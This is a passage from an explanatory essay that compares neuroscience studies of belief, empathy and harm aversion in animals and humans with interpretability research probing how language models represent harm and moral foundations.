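| The same, but Tom's belief is true because he watched the move through a window | 77% |
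| The photograph is still accurate or out of date | 50% |
| The patient's own imagined belief is true or false | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. The jar also moves in the story with the window, so if the cells had only registered that something had changed place, they would have responded as if Tom's belief were false. The last row comes from another 112 neurons recorded in four patients. Some of those cells tracked the patient's own imagined beliefs, but they were largely different from the cells that tracked other people's beliefs.

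The cells also carried some of the content of the belief. A decoder could tell which of six groups of items the belief was about (containers, foods, animals and so on) with 64% accuracy when it compared one group with all the others. In a harder test, the decoder had to get four things right at once: whether the question involved a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it concerned an item's identity or its location, and which group of items it concerned. It succeeded 36% of the time, compared with $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, for guessing.

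The decoder's accuracy at telling true beliefs from false ones fell from 72% when patients answered correctly to 56% when they answered incorrectly, although the cells were about as active overall. As with the scans of people assigning blame, this link suggests that the brain uses the information but doesn't prove it.

None of the main stories was about harm. The cells could help people judge accidents, but they also respond to beliefs about a misplaced jar. Signals for breaking social norms appear elsewhere. Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, recorded neurons in patients playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Cells that probably release dopamine tracked whether an offer was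 better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the other player was a human than a computer. This signal is closer to one for harm, because an unfair offer leaves someone worse off than a fair one. But the patient was the one who lost out, and the signal depended on the patient's expectations, which can shift until bad treatment seems normal.

### A neighbour's shock

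Scans show activity in the human anterior cingulate cortex both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. Either the same cells respond to both, or two groups of cells share the same voxels. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from the corresponding region in 17 rats to find out which.

A few weeks earlier, the researchers had shocked each rat's feet while playing a tone, because rats that have never been shocked react little when another rat is. With the electrodes in place, each rat watched another rat receive shocks. The researchers also heated the observing rat's paw or tail with a laser enough to hurt, and played the tone again, which frightened the rat without causing pain. For comparison, they sometimes delivered the shock to a grid beside the other rat, or aimed the laser just past the observing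 rat.

They were able to follow 84 cells through every part of the experiment, and 73 of these responded to something. Of the 73, 59 responded to the other rat's shock. Carrillo and colleagues then asked what else those 59 cells responded to:

| Other responses | Cells |
|---|---|
| Own pain only | 25 |
| The frightening tone only | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

So 28 of the 59 responded to the rat's own pain as well as the other's. At the threshold the researchers used, about three would have done so by chance. The cells can't simply have been responding to a sound, because the shocked rats squeaked and jumped, but the rats hurt by the laser didn't squeak like that. The two kinds of pain therefore reached the cells through different senses.

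Cells of different kinds were mixed throughout the region. When Carrillo and colleagues used a coarser signal, which pools neurons within about 0.2 millimetres, 12% of recording sites responded to all three events, compared with 4% of single cells. The overall difference between the two methods fell just short of statistical significance, but it fits what we would expect if pooling blurs pain and fear together. Voxels are much larger than 0.2 millimetres, so they could blur the two even more.

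Overlap alone doesn't prove a shared code. A cell might fire most for severe pain in the rat itself but for mild pain in the other rat, so reading pain intensity from that cell would require a different rule for each case. To test whether a single rule works for both, Carrillo and colleagues used cross-decoding. They trained a linear decoder to estimate the intensity of the other rat's shocks, then applied it without retraining to the pulses recorded while the laser was hitting the observer.

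The decoder worked, with a correlation of 0.66 between the estimated and actual intensity of the laser. But its estimates didn't rise steadily with intensity. It gave similar values to a harmless warm laser and to one that missed, and a higher value only to the laser that hurt. The reverse test failed, as a decoder trained on the rat's own pain could not decode the other rat's (r = 0.13).

Two invented cells show how this can happen. Cell A fires 10 times for either rat's pain, while cell B fires 30 times for the rat's own pain and not at all for the other's. A decoder trained on the other rat's pain has to rely on A, so it also detects the rat's own pain. A decoder trained on the rat's own pain will probably rely on B, which gives the clearer signal, and so miss the other's pain. In the actual data, the seven cells used by the first decoder also carried information about the laser, while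 the four used by the second carried none about the other rat's shocks. Transfer did work both ways among 11 cells chosen because they responded to both kinds of pain, but choosing cells that way made transfer much more likely.

Some cells in the region share a code for the rat's own pain and another's, while others respond only to its own. This differs from what Jamali and colleagues found for beliefs, where the cells for self and other were mostly distinct. It also bears on Byrnes's proposal that thoughts of someone else's pain activate predictors that learned from one's own. Carrillo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the overlap. A shocked rat hears itself squeak while in pain, so the sound becomes linked to its pain cells, and another rat's squeak then activates them. If they are right, experience with the laser, which doesn't make rats squeak, should sensitise a rat to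 another's shocks less than being shocked does.

### Pain or excitement

A strong shock is startling no matter which rat receives it, so cells that follow its intensity might be tracking salience (how much an event grabs attention) or arousal instead of pain. The decoding result doesn't rule this out, because the decoder would transfer from one rat to the other just as well if the shared signal were arousal.

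The frightening tone partly controlled for this. It also grabs attention, yet most of the shared cells didn't respond to it. But the tone produced a weaker response in the region as a whole, so it may have been less exciting than the laser. It signalled that pain might come later, while the laser hurt immediately. Carrillo and colleagues also played the tone a day after the other tests, so some cells could have drifted away from the electrodes overnight.

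A better control would be something exciting and pleasant. In *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022) describe recordings from 139 cells in the same region while rats received a sugar pellet, a shock or nothing, or saw one of these go to another rat. Firing rose before a shock meant for the other rat, but only if that rat was present. Firing also rose when the recorded rat was about to get a pellet, and the cells that fired more for its own shocks tended to fire more for its own pellets. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the population mostly directs attention to important events, whether good or bad, although some cells responded only to shocks or only to rewards.

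The two sets of findings can both be right, because a region can contain a few pain cells among many attention cells. But nobody has ruled out in these experiments that the cells Carrillo and colleagues found would also respond to a pellet. Until someone does, "shared code for distress" is a reasonable guess, and "shared code for pain" is a less certain one. Neither would be a code for harm, because the rat sees another rat squeak and jump, but the task doesn't require it to consider what would have happened without the shock or whether anyone meant to cause it.

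### Switching the region off

Carrillo and colleagues also tested whether rats use the signals. They injected six other rats in the anterior cingulate cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nearby neurons, and eight with salt water. Rats freeze when they are afraid. The rats given salt water froze about as much when they saw another rat being shocked as when they heard the frightening tone. Muscimol greatly reduced freezing at the other rat's shocks but had no detectable effect on freezing at the tone.

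The region therefore contributes specifically to catching fear from another animal, and the drug didn't just make the rats calmer or more mobile. This experiment can't show whether the shared cells are responsible, because muscimol also silences all the cells around them. Vázquez and colleagues mention a more selective experiment, in which researchers used light to silence only the cingulate neurons that connect to part of the amygdala. The animals then had trouble learning to fear something by watching what happened to another animal.

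Freezing doesn't help the victim, but in Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, the observer could stop the shocks. A rat chose between two levers that gave the same food. Once it had shown a preference, usually for the lever that was easier to press, pressing that lever also shocked a rat next door. On average, rats shifted away from it, whether or not they knew the victim. They also did so when the harmful lever gave two pellets and the other gave one, but not when the harmful lever gave three.

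The rats differed widely, which the averages don't show. Only 9 of 24 switched levers clearly enough for the change to stand out from chance. A control group heard and saw as many shocks, but at times unrelated to the levers, and didn't change its choices. So the rats that switched had learned that pressing one lever led to the other rat's distress, and weren't merely upset.

Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex weakened this effect, and the treated rats kept pressing the lever that delivered shocks. They could still change levers when the one they had avoided came with extra food, which suggests the drug hadn't made them generally inflexible. But this check included only 13 animals across both groups.

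Learning that one's own action causes another's distress comes closer to a concept of harm than freezing does, because it involves comparing two acts. But a rat could learn this without representing harm if it simply found the squeaks unpleasant. Rats that had never felt a shock showed no clear shift as a group, which fits the idea that the squeaks remind rats of their own past pain. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, told National Geographic that it is hard to know whether the rats are helping the victim or themselves, and that people's reasons for good deeds are no simpler.

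A lever that silently took food from the neighbour's dish would help to separate these possibilities, because the neighbour would be worse off but give no sign of it. A rat that cared only about squeaks would press the lever as often as before. So would a rat that didn't notice the missing food, so the experimenter would first have to check that the rat could tell the food was gone. Later work has instead made rats give up more food to spare the neighbour. In a version by Hess and colleagues that *Exploring rodent prosociality* reviews, the harmless lever gave no food at all. Females delivered more shocks than males to get food, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

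### Juice for the other monkey

The anterior cingulate cortex may also matter when good things happen to others. In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) trained six monkeys to read symbols that showed who would get juice: the monkey itself, a second monkey or neither. The trained monkey could accept or refuse each offer. All six accepted more offers of juice for the other monkey than for nobody, though they got no juice themselves in either case.

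The researchers then destroyed most of this region in three of the monkeys. With the old symbols, all three still favoured the other monkey, but the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 13 percentage points to 6. With new symbols, none developed a reliable preference in 40 sessions. They quickly learned which new symbol meant juice for themselves, so the damage hadn't stopped them from learning in general.

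The contrast between old and new symbols may mean that the monkeys had come to like the old symbols themselves, much as a person can keep a habit of giving after losing the feeling that started it. On this reading, the region supplies the signal from which an animal learns to value what happens to others, and other parts of the brain store the result. Pupil measurements partly support this reading. The monkeys' pupils were still wider when nobody would get juice than when the other monkey would, so their brains still distinguished the two outcomes after the monkeys had stopped choosing between them.

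The experiment had only three monkeys per group, though, and one of the three healthy monkeys also failed to form a preference with the new symbols. If the surgery made no difference and two of the six monkeys were going to learn anyway, both learners would come from the healthy group in 3 of the 15 possible pairs, so the observed split would occur by luck one time in five. Luck is less likely given that all six had learned the original symbols, but the experiment needs repeating with more animals. Two of the injured monkeys also developed a weak tendency to give juice to an empty collection jar, which nobody has explained.

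This task concerns how much another animal's gains count, which is an input to the formal definitions of harm, not a concept of harm itself. Since no one suffers in the task, it can't be about a reaction to distress.

### Steve, Nathan and the shelf

In people, researchers can disturb a patch of cortex briefly with magnetic pulses or with a weak current through the scalp. Most of the moral experiments have targeted the right temporoparietal junction, because its activity patterns distinguish accidents from intentional harm. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used stories such as one in which Steve puts a box on a shelf above Nathan. Steve thinks the shelf will hold, or thinks it will break, and it holds or breaks. The researchers also compared their results with those of earlier studies:

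| Stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction | Failed attempts to harm | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic pulses that inhibit it | more permissible | no effect |
| Current that inhibits it and excites the left side | more permissible | no effect |
| Current that inhibits it and excites the left frontal area | no effect | no effect |
| Current that excites it and inhibits the left frontal area | no effect | more permissible |
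| Leloup and colleagues, weaker inhibiting current | no effect | slightly more blame |
| Leloup and colleagues, stronger inhibiting current | no effect | less punishment |

If the region helps people take intentions into account, inhibiting it should make them more lenient towards failed attempts and harsher towards accidents. Exciting it should do the opposite. Most effects in the table go in the expected direction, but no experiment supported both halves of the prediction, and the increase in blame in the fifth row was only marginally significant. The effect in the last row goes in the opposite direction. A stronger current of the "inhibiting" kind may not inhibit more, and could even have excited the region, but that explanation is easy to offer after the fact. The current in the second row also made people more lenient towards acts in which nobody intended or suffered harm, which suggests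 that it affected something besides how people take intentions into account.

Leloup and colleagues argue that the region weighs circumstances that reduce a person's responsibility, such as Steve not knowing that the shelf would break. Someone who tries to cause harm and fails has no such excuse, which would explain why their stimulation affected only judgments of accidents. This wouldn't explain the results in the first two rows, so they suggest that the region has several roles and that the wording of the question determines which one an experiment detects. Earlier studies asked whether the act was permissible, while Leloup and colleagues asked how much blame or punishment Steve deserved.

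On any of these readings, the stimulation changes how people judge Steve, but nothing suggests it changes whether they recognise that Nathan got hurt, which the stories state outright. The results are good evidence that the region influences moral judgment, somewhat weaker evidence that it does so through intentions, and no evidence that it holds a concept of harm.

Lasting damage gives a different kind of evidence, because the brain has time to adapt. Basile and colleagues note that people with damage to the inner frontal regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, can have trouble noticing or identifying other people's emotions. The ability to reason about what others think seems to hold up better. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* reports that patients with such damage could still work out what others think in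 strategic interactions, including what others think about someone else's thoughts.

The cells that tracked Tom's belief about the jar were in the upper part of the same broad region, so this result makes it harder to argue that people need those cells to understand what others believe. The damage may have spared that part in some patients, or other regions may carry the same information. A strategic game and a story about a jar may also call on different abilities. But even if a cell's activity predicts another person's belief, people may not need that cell to understand the belief.

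## Reading harm from the activations of language models

Researchers can easily train a probe for harm because they can record everything a language model computes. They can also repeat the experiment on a dozen models and examine the same model at different points in its training, even before it has learned anything. Finding out what the probe responds to is still hard.

### Five foundations in fourteen models

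Yu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of five moral foundations: care/harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights each. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model trained further to follow instructions.

Yu and colleagues started from short descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists had written to illustrate the moral foundations, similar to those people rate in brain scanners. A language model expanded the set to about 200 descriptions per category, and humans checked the additions. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for its descriptions and those for descriptions of the other foundations, or of breaches of social convention. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with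 a foundation. This was a demanding test because Reddit arguments read very differently from one-sentence descriptions of misdeeds.

In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher along its direction than the comparison texts did, and this held for all five foundations. The differences were modest, though. A common way to express them is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yu and colleagues found values above 0.55 in every case. They also measured the distance $d$ between the two sets of scores in standard deviations, and it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, then

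$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The largest distance, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, gives about 0.69. So even the best direction would put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order, and every figure comes from the layer where that direction worked best.

The base models have these directions, so a model can evidently learn them just by predicting text. Further training made care much easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in about a third of the layers, meaning that moral posts scored below a typical breach of convention. Further training reduced this to 4%. Anyone who reads a moral direction from a base model therefore has to check first that it points the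 right way in the layer they use.

Yu and colleagues picked the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction to see what it consisted of. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, care split into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress.

They also added the directions to the activations while the models filled in a questionnaire about moral values. The answers shifted in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. Adding the ten features alone had a larger effect in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried. Later layers therefore respond to these directions, but a questionnaire is a narrow test of how a model uses them. A model's answers may agree more strongly that suffering matters even if the model still fails to identify the suffering that the swindler's letter would cause.

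The same pushes also shifted the models' answers about political ideology. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of shared structure, because people's moral and political views are also correlated. The shift could equally mean that the directions partly encode politics, just as the arrow in the toy network partly encoded weapons.

### What six moral directions have in common

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models separate morality into several dimensions instead of placing everything on a single scale of harm. This would favour moral foundations theory over dyadic morality. However, part of the result comes from how they built some of the directions. Write the average activation for foundation $k$ as $m + u_k$, where $m$ is whatever all the moral texts share and $u_k$ is particular to that foundation. Subtracting the average of the other foundations gives

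$$(m + u_k) - (m + \bar u) = u_k - \bar u$$

and $m$ drops out. If $m$ were perceived harm, directions built this way would contain none of it. The directions built against breaches of convention do keep $m$, apart from anything that moral and conventional wrongs share. But finding that directions differ doesn't tell us whether they also have something in common.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) kept the shared part by contrasting moral sentences with neutral ones. The experiments used three small open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and six foundations, the same five plus liberty. A language model wrote the sentences, and each moral sentence had a neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained one linear probe per foundation to tell the moral sentences from their neutral counterparts.

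Reblitz-Richardson then compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the model had a single detector for wrongdoing, all the cosines would be close to 1. If it treated the foundations as unrelated, they would be close to 0. These are the cosines in a middle layer of the smallest model:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Average |
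|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | – | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | – | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | – | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Sanctity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | – | 0.24 |

The overall average cosine is 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are mostly separate but all point partly the same way. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, using the same number of sentences and the same kind of neutral twins, and their average cosine was 0.013.

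Without the twins, directions can look related even when the concepts are not. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts, because each direction then included a step away from the same neutral sentences.

The shared moral component may reflect emotion rather than harm or even morality, because moral sentences are usually emotionally charged and the neutral ones are not. Training probes on emotional but non-moral sentences and matched neutral ones would separate emotion from morality. Reblitz-Richardson suggests this experiment but did not run it.

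In the table, the care/harm direction has the lowest average cosine with the others. This counts slightly against dyadic morality, because if perceived harm were the common core of morality, that direction should lie closest to the rest. The evidence is weak, because the care/harm direction was also the least stable when Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled data, and noise pushes cosines towards zero.

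Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another because they hold groups together. This predicted division doesn't appear in the table, where the average cosine is 0.27 within the groups and 0.26 between them. But the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had been the best of the ten, the p-value would have been 0.10.

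Each probe also had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 32 pairs of sentences to learn from. With so few examples, a probe can nearly always separate its training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test sets had only 16 sentences per foundation, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

Reblitz-Richardson also computed a second set of directions from descriptions that psychologists had written, with five per foundation. In the larger model, the cosine between the two directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had an average cosine of 0.41. An average of five descriptions is noisy, which lowers the same-foundation cosines. Even so, a direction for care seems to reflect the sentences it came from at least as much as it reflects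 care.

The two papers' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Both found distinct directions, and Reblitz-Richardson also found that these directions overlap, much as the brain scans found both shared and separate responses. Dyadic morality requires that the shared part vary with how much harm people perceive, and neither paper shows that it does.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied harm in the narrower sense of requests a chatbot should not fulfil. They divided these requests into 55 kinds, from racial hatred to employment scams, and trained one probe for each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

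To find out how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy, they used singular value decomposition. It finds perpendicular axes for a set of directions and orders them by how much of the set each one accounts for. Write $\sigma_i^2$ for the amount that axis $i$ accounts for. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes that together reach a share $\tau$ of the total:

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55}\sigma_i^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

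With $\tau$ at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the total. If the 55 directions have similar lengths and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the first axis accounts for $(1 + 54c)/55$ of the total, so $c$ must be at least about 0.95. This suggests that the model represents scams and racial hatred in almost the same direction, unlike betrayal and cruelty in the previous experiment.

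The difference may come largely from the baseline. Shah and colleagues used only 10 prompts for each kind of harm and contrasted them all with the same 10 harmless prompts. A shared baseline makes unrelated concepts look alike, as the 0.53 shows. With so few harmless prompts, each probe could learn little more than how to recognise those ten.

The words that triggered the probes also suggest this. On passages of web text, the highest-scoring words for the weapons probe included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of the ten words listed for the data theft probe were also on the list for the weapons probe.

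Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still accurate, so even if one axis describes the probes, it doesn't hold all the information in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In an exploratory write-up for the online forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested seven kinds of harm with 1,000 prompts each and got less uniform results. The directions for violence, financial crime, other non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons lay close together. Those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the one for privacy violations was the furthest. Much of this arrangement was already present before the model was trained, even though it looks like a sensible map of the concept of harm.

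### A network that has learned nothing

Maruyama and Pace studied 39 of the checkpoints (copies saved throughout training) that Ai2 has published for its open model Olmo 3 7B. The first dates from before training, when all the weights are random. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions from harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, then measured how well these directions separated new prompts from the same two collections.

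The probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the start of training and stayed near the ceiling throughout, although the researchers had expected it to rise as the model learned. An untrained network with random weights can't have a concept of harm, so the probe must have been using something else.

An untrained network still converts every word into a fixed, random list of numbers. Harmful prompts contain words such as "steal" and "bomb" more often than ordinary instructions do, so the average activations of the two groups differ. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random lists typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so one word's numbers hardly interfere with another's. The difference in means therefore works as a keyword filter, giving a new prompt a high score if it shares words with the harmful prompts in the training set.

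To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. They also borrowed prompts from the study by Wang and colleagues that found probes relying on trigger words. Some of the borrowed harmless prompts are edited copies of harmful ones, with the same structure but innocent content.

| Test prompts | AUROC at the earliest checkpoints |
|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training prompts | about 0.9 or higher |
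| The same requests in different words | about 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts and harmless copies with the same structure | about 0.5 to 0.7 |

The untrained network did much worse when the prompts were reworded, and worse still when their structure was matched. When the harmless copies also had new phrasing, early scores rose again because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in style. Making a test set more varied can therefore accidentally introduce a shortcut.

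The trained model does encode more about harm than the untrained one. Its scores on the reworded prompts rose during training and ended high. Training can explain only the improvement over the untrained network. The original test set left almost no room for improvement, so an AUROC of 0.95 there would have shown almost nothing about what the model had learned.

The moral sentences with neutral twins pass this check. Reblitz-Richardson ran the same probes on OLMo-2 1B before training and got 51% accuracy, about chance. Accuracy rose to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. The probes therefore detect something the network has learned, though this early in training it may be mostly which words are related.

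Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels "harmful" and "harmless" 20 times and computed a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but single runs at the later checkpoints varied widely. A trained network's activations lie mostly along a few strong axes, and shuffled labels can line up with one of them by chance, so a high score from a single run of a small study may be luck.

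The early directions also failed when Maruyama and Pace used them to steer the finished model. They either made its text incoherent or did not reliably change how often it refused requests. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed the refusal rate at least modestly. Refusal is an imperfect measure, because refusing a request and recognising it as harmful are separate in chat models. Still, these results suggest that a direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly before it usefully influences what the model does.

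### New phrasing and new styles

Shah and colleagues tested their probes on harmful requests from a different collection and on school mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The probes usually classified the mathematics correctly, and most of the errors were harmful requests classified as harmless. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probes missed even more harmful requests. Mathematics problems are also about the easiest harmless texts to classify, so the brochure for the weapons museum would be a better test.

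A probe can also classify texts poorly even when its direction separates moral texts from matched neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to short dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the proper procedure would take hours. The probes for authority and loyalty, which were trained on plain single sentences, did barely better than guessing on the dilemmas. But when Reblitz-Richardson compared each dilemma with its matched neutral version, the dilemma scored higher more than 95% of the time for every foundation.

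A probe can score the moral text higher in every pair and still misclassify the neutral ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that plain moral sentences score 3 and their neutral twins score 1, so training sets the probe's cut-off at 2. If dilemmas score 6 and their neutral twins score 4, the probe ranks every pair correctly but flags all the texts, because they all score above 2. A chatbot monitor scores one text at a time, without a neutral twin for comparison, so it needs a cut-off that suits the text's style. Its designers could adjust the cut-off using some examples in the new style, which is easier than finding a new direction. When accuracy drops, it is worth checking the cut-off before concluding that the model encodes the concept differently in the new setting.

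A designer who knows a model's directions for care and authority still knows little about how it represents a case in which they conflict. Each dilemma set two foundations against each other, so Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane of the two foundations involved. About 12% did, compared with 4% for foundations that were not involved. Some of the remaining 88% probably reflects the storytelling style.

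Probes trained without labels have a different weakness, since no label specifies which property they should pick out. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested one such method on 16 models. They wrote pairs of sentences, such as one that calls a group of people inferior and the same sentence with "not" added. They then made two versions of each sentence, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". The probe is trained to give the two versions scores that add up to about 1, and to avoid scores near 0.5. The researchers interpret its score as how far the model treats the sentence as true.

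One of their measures, the contradiction index, combines the scores for the safe sentence ($p$) and the harmful one ($\bar p$):

$$CI = p_{\text{yes}}\,\bar p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}\,\bar p_{\text{no}}$$

The index is high when the model seems to accept both sentences or reject both. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe sentence and 0.14 for the harmful one, the index is about 0.20. If they are 0.85 and 0.88, it is about 0.77.

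As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had handled the original pairs consistently, but not those of the others. The consistent models therefore seem to respond to the meaning of "not", rather than just to an extra word. This is a stricter test than telling bomb-making from recipes, because the two sentences in each pair differ by only one word. But it measures whether a model accepts a demeaning claim, which is a small part of recognising harm.

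### Neurons or learned features

All of these probes read a direction across thousands of numbers. A probe can detect a concept this way without showing which parts of the network produced the signal. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break these directions down because they assume that individual neurons mix too many concepts. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this assumption implies.

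The neurons in question belong to the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An activation works as a running total, and each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers $w_j$ to it, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active, $a_j$:

$$h' = h + \sum_j a_j w_j$$

This resembles the formula for a sparse autoencoder, but the $w_j$ are the network's own weights, so the sum is exact. An autoencoder only approximates the activation and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

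Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs for one simple task, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. They ranked the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 of the several hundred thousand neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

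Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because they measured the MLP's combined output instead of individual neurons, which made the sets about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for steps in recalling facts, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. But grammar and geography have clear right answers, and harm may need many more neurons.

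A neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs may represent a single concept when judged by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the running total. The study found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts depended on many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

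Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% have two related jobs. On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts usually started with one and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job.

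Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

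In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) argues that how readable a network looks depends on the prompts one studies. This is a problem because people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Probes for harm have the same problem, since they can work very well on one set of prompts and poorly on another.

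Researchers at Anthropic do not all agree either. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still assumed that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even with a perfect set of features, large weights can connect features that never occur together, so the weights alone may suggest a relationship that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

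If neurons are readable, a researcher could trace where a harm score comes from. Take the dot product of a harm direction $v$ with both sides of the earlier formula:

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h + \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot w_j)$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron's contribution to the score. If a museum brochure scores high and nearly all of the score comes from neurons that promote words about weapons, the researcher knows that the direction partly represents weapons, without needing a new dataset. The neurons don't account for the whole score, because the attention part of each layer also contributes by copying information from other tokens.

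If harm works like the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied, the concept would be located in many neurons for things like injury, poison and theft, rather than in a single neuron, and we could interpret each one on its own. Together, these neurons wouldn't yet amount to a concept of harm in the fuller sense, because they can all be active without anything in the network comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

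Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using neurons to detect harmful text. They selected the neurons by what activates them and what they add, without labelled examples. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled text. Part of that gap may come from accidental differences between the harmful and harmless texts in the dataset. A trained classifier can exploit these, as the probes did on the untrained Olmo, and this raises its score whenever the test set has the same differences. The selected neurons had less opportunity to exploit them because they weren't fitted to the labels. On reworded prompts with closely matched harmless counterparts, the neurons might come closer to the classifiers or even beat them.

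## Changing harm-related directions and weights inside language models

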